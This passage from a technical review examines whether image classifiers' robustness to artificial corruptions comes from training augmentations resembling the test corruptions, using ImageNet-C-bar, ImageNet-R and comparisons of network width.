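They then drew a large sample *A* of the alterations used in training and found the one closest to the average effect of a corruption *c*:

$$d=\min_{a\in A}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)]\big\|.$$

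They call *d* the minimal sample distance. Suppose that a corruption changes two features by (10, 0) on average, and that three training alterations change them by (0, 0), (1, 8) and (9, 1). The third alteration is closest to the corruption, so *d* is about 1.4. The average of the three alterations is about 7.3 from the corruption.

The closest alteration is used because a network can learn from rare examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error rate on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise. If the same holds for web data, even a small share of blurred or noisy photographs could make those corruptions familiar.

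The team calculated the distance *d* for 512 combinations of nine simple alterations and trained a network on each. A smaller distance went with a lower error rate, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C. Solarization, for example, brought the training images closer to impulse noise, since both add bright pixels. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies widely among ordinary photographs.

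### Rankings that change on unfamiliar corruptions

If similarity explains much of a method's success, the method should help less on corruptions that resemble neither ImageNet-C nor the training alterations. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar") to test this. They wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten furthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space, including checkerboards, sparkles and wave patterns. They matched the overall difficulty to ImageNet-C's for a network with ordinary training, and chose the corruptions before looking at results for other methods.

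The table gives ResNet-50's error rate in per cent. Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches of the training images, and ANT trains on noise that a second network has learned to make difficult for the classifier.

| Training method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C̄ | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
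| Repainted photographs | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix perform equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian loses almost all of its benefit, while AugMix keeps more than half. Methods that alter images in many ways generally keep more of their benefit, probably because at least one alteration is likely to resemble a new corruption.

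These results also depend on which ten corruptions the test includes. Without two of them, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would have error rates of 57.2% and 57.3%, almost the same as ordinary training at 57.4%.

Five models that owe their robustness mainly to other causes did not do consistently worse on ImageNet-C̄ than on ImageNet-C. A small vision transformer's error rate fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on ImageNet-C̄. The error rate of the ResNeXt-101 trained on Instagram pictures rose slightly, from 38.1% to 39.2%, so the advantage of web-scale training isn't limited to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The Instagram pictures could still have included similar corruptions, because Mintun and colleagues chose the new corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, not unlike those in Instagram pictures.

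More recent methods show the same pattern. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, added computer-generated images to the training set and altered some of the images to look like paintings. They combined this with TrivialAugment, which applies one randomly chosen alteration to each image. The table shows the per cent accuracy of WideResNet-28-4 with each method, taken from the best of three training runs. Random Erasing blanks out a rectangle in the image.

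| Training method | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C̄ | Tiny ImageNet-C | Tiny ImageNet-C̄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.1 | 46.7 | 24.7 | 31.0 |
| Random Erasing | 48.8 | 52.3 | 26.4 | 32.1 |
| Random Erasing and noise | 62.4 | 55.9 | 27.5 | 33.3 |
| Mixup and CutMix | 53.0 | 58.1 | 30.3 | 38.2 |
| AugMix | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 | 34.0 |
| TrivialAugment | 65.0 | 58.6 | 39.6 | 37.4 |
| Generated and repainted pictures with TrivialAugment | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 | 44.7 |

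AugMix beats the combination of Mixup and CutMix by 10 points on CIFAR-100-C but by only 0.2 points on the dissimilar corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, the order reverses. Adding noise to Random Erasing raised accuracy by almost 14 points on CIFAR-100-C but by less than 4 on CIFAR-100-C̄, even though Siedel and colleagues had excluded every type of noise in the test sets.

The paper's own method gives the highest accuracy in all four columns, so it isn't merely fitted to the older corruptions. In a longer training run with further alterations, it reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C and 88.4% on CIFAR-10-C̄, and 74.9% and 64.3% on the CIFAR-100 versions. The 10.6-point gap on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.4 points after ordinary training, suggests that part of the higher score still comes from the training alterations resembling the older corruptions.

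### From artificial corruptions to natural changes

Even corruptions that no model has seen are generated by a program, so robustness to them may not carry over to unmodified photographs. Taori and colleagues tested whether it does, using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. One of their tests on unmodified photographs used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet photographs.

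Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it explained about 6% of the variation. Architecture made little difference beyond its effect on clean accuracy. Models with much more training data did best, but their gains were small and inconsistent. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above its expected accuracy, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below its own.

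This result is less surprising because ImageNetV2 doesn't consist of noisy or blurred pictures, and there is little reason to expect a method that protects against noise to help with other kinds of pictures. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* with natural tests closer to the artificial ones. They collected 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr and found that every kind of method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these. This is direct evidence that artificial blur can stand in for real blur, although the collection is small and doesn't cover noise, fog or snow.

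"The Many Faces of Robustness" also introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of ImageNet objects, including paintings, toys and embroideries. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix, which alter the training images, lowered ResNet-50's error rate on these renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error rate on ordinary photographs of the same classes hardly changed. Other natural changes were harder to overcome. Networks trained on North American shopfronts made about twice as many errors on French ones, and none of the methods of altering training images helped much.

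The two teams disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues also found that DeepAugment with AugMix gave substantial effective robustness on ImageNet-R. Mintun and colleagues plausibly explain the remaining conflict by suggesting that robustness carries over when the natural change resembles the artificial one, but they did not test this on natural images.

ImageNet-R gives another example of exposure. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many labelled images as ImageNet, lowered ResNet-50's error rate by only 1.1 percentage points. Pretraining a ResNeXt-101 on a billion Instagram images lowered its error rate from 57.5% to 24.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude them. Without examining the training images, one can't tell whether ImageNet-R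 contains anything new to the Instagram model.

### What exposure means for comparisons of width

Larger models are often trained on more data, so their scores can reflect both their size and their exposure to the corruptions. These effects are especially hard to separate in vision-language models. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes such models as fairly robust to many common corruptions, "presumably" because these effects are frequent in their training data. Studies disagree about whether larger vision-language models are more robust. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that transformers with larger capacity were the most robust, while *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) reports that robustness does not depend simply on the number of parameters. Neither finding isolates the effect of size, or of width in particular, unless the models being compared were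 trained on the same images.

Networks trained only on ImageNet are more informative, and Li and colleagues tested several on LAION-C. The table shows their per cent accuracy on the luminance checkerboard and their average across the other five distortions.

| Network | Clean ImageNet | LAION-C | Luminance checkerboard | Other five distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81.2 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 19.2 |
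| Wide ResNet-50 | 81.5 | 24.0 | 45.0 | 19.8 |
| Wide ResNet-101 | 78.8 | 21.4 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.3 | 20.0 | 25.2 | 19.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 77.3 | 19.2 | 23.2 | 18.4 |

Wide ResNet-50 is 4 points more accurate than ResNet-50, but nearly all of the gap comes from the luminance checkerboard. On the other distortions, the two are less than a point apart. They also had different training recipes, and Wide ResNet-101, which is just as wide, did no better than ResNet-50 on the checkerboard. The recipe is therefore a more likely cause of the gap than width.

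The two DenseNets are easier to compare because they have the same clean accuracy. DenseNet-161 has more channels per layer and DenseNet-201 has more layers, yet their LAION-C scores differ by less than a point. Li and colleagues designed the benchmark to detect differences of about 3 points, so this result favours neither width nor depth.

Two networks trained on the same images have the same exposure to corruptions. But if some of those images are blurred, the wider network might handle blur better because it learns more from those examples, not because its channels protect it from an unfamiliar corruption. ImageNet's training photographs probably include blur and similar flaws, since Hooker and colleagues' volunteers noticed them in some of its test photographs.

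Strisciuglio and colleagues' WideResNet comparisons largely avoid these difficulties, because all the networks were trained on the same small CIFAR-10 photographs without added noise. Kim and colleagues' vision transformers were all pretrained on ImageNet-21k, so unequal exposure to web data can't explain their results either, but differences in how the training images were altered still could. Training these transformers with the same alterations at every width, then testing them on ImageNet-C̄, would show how much of the wider models' advantage remains.
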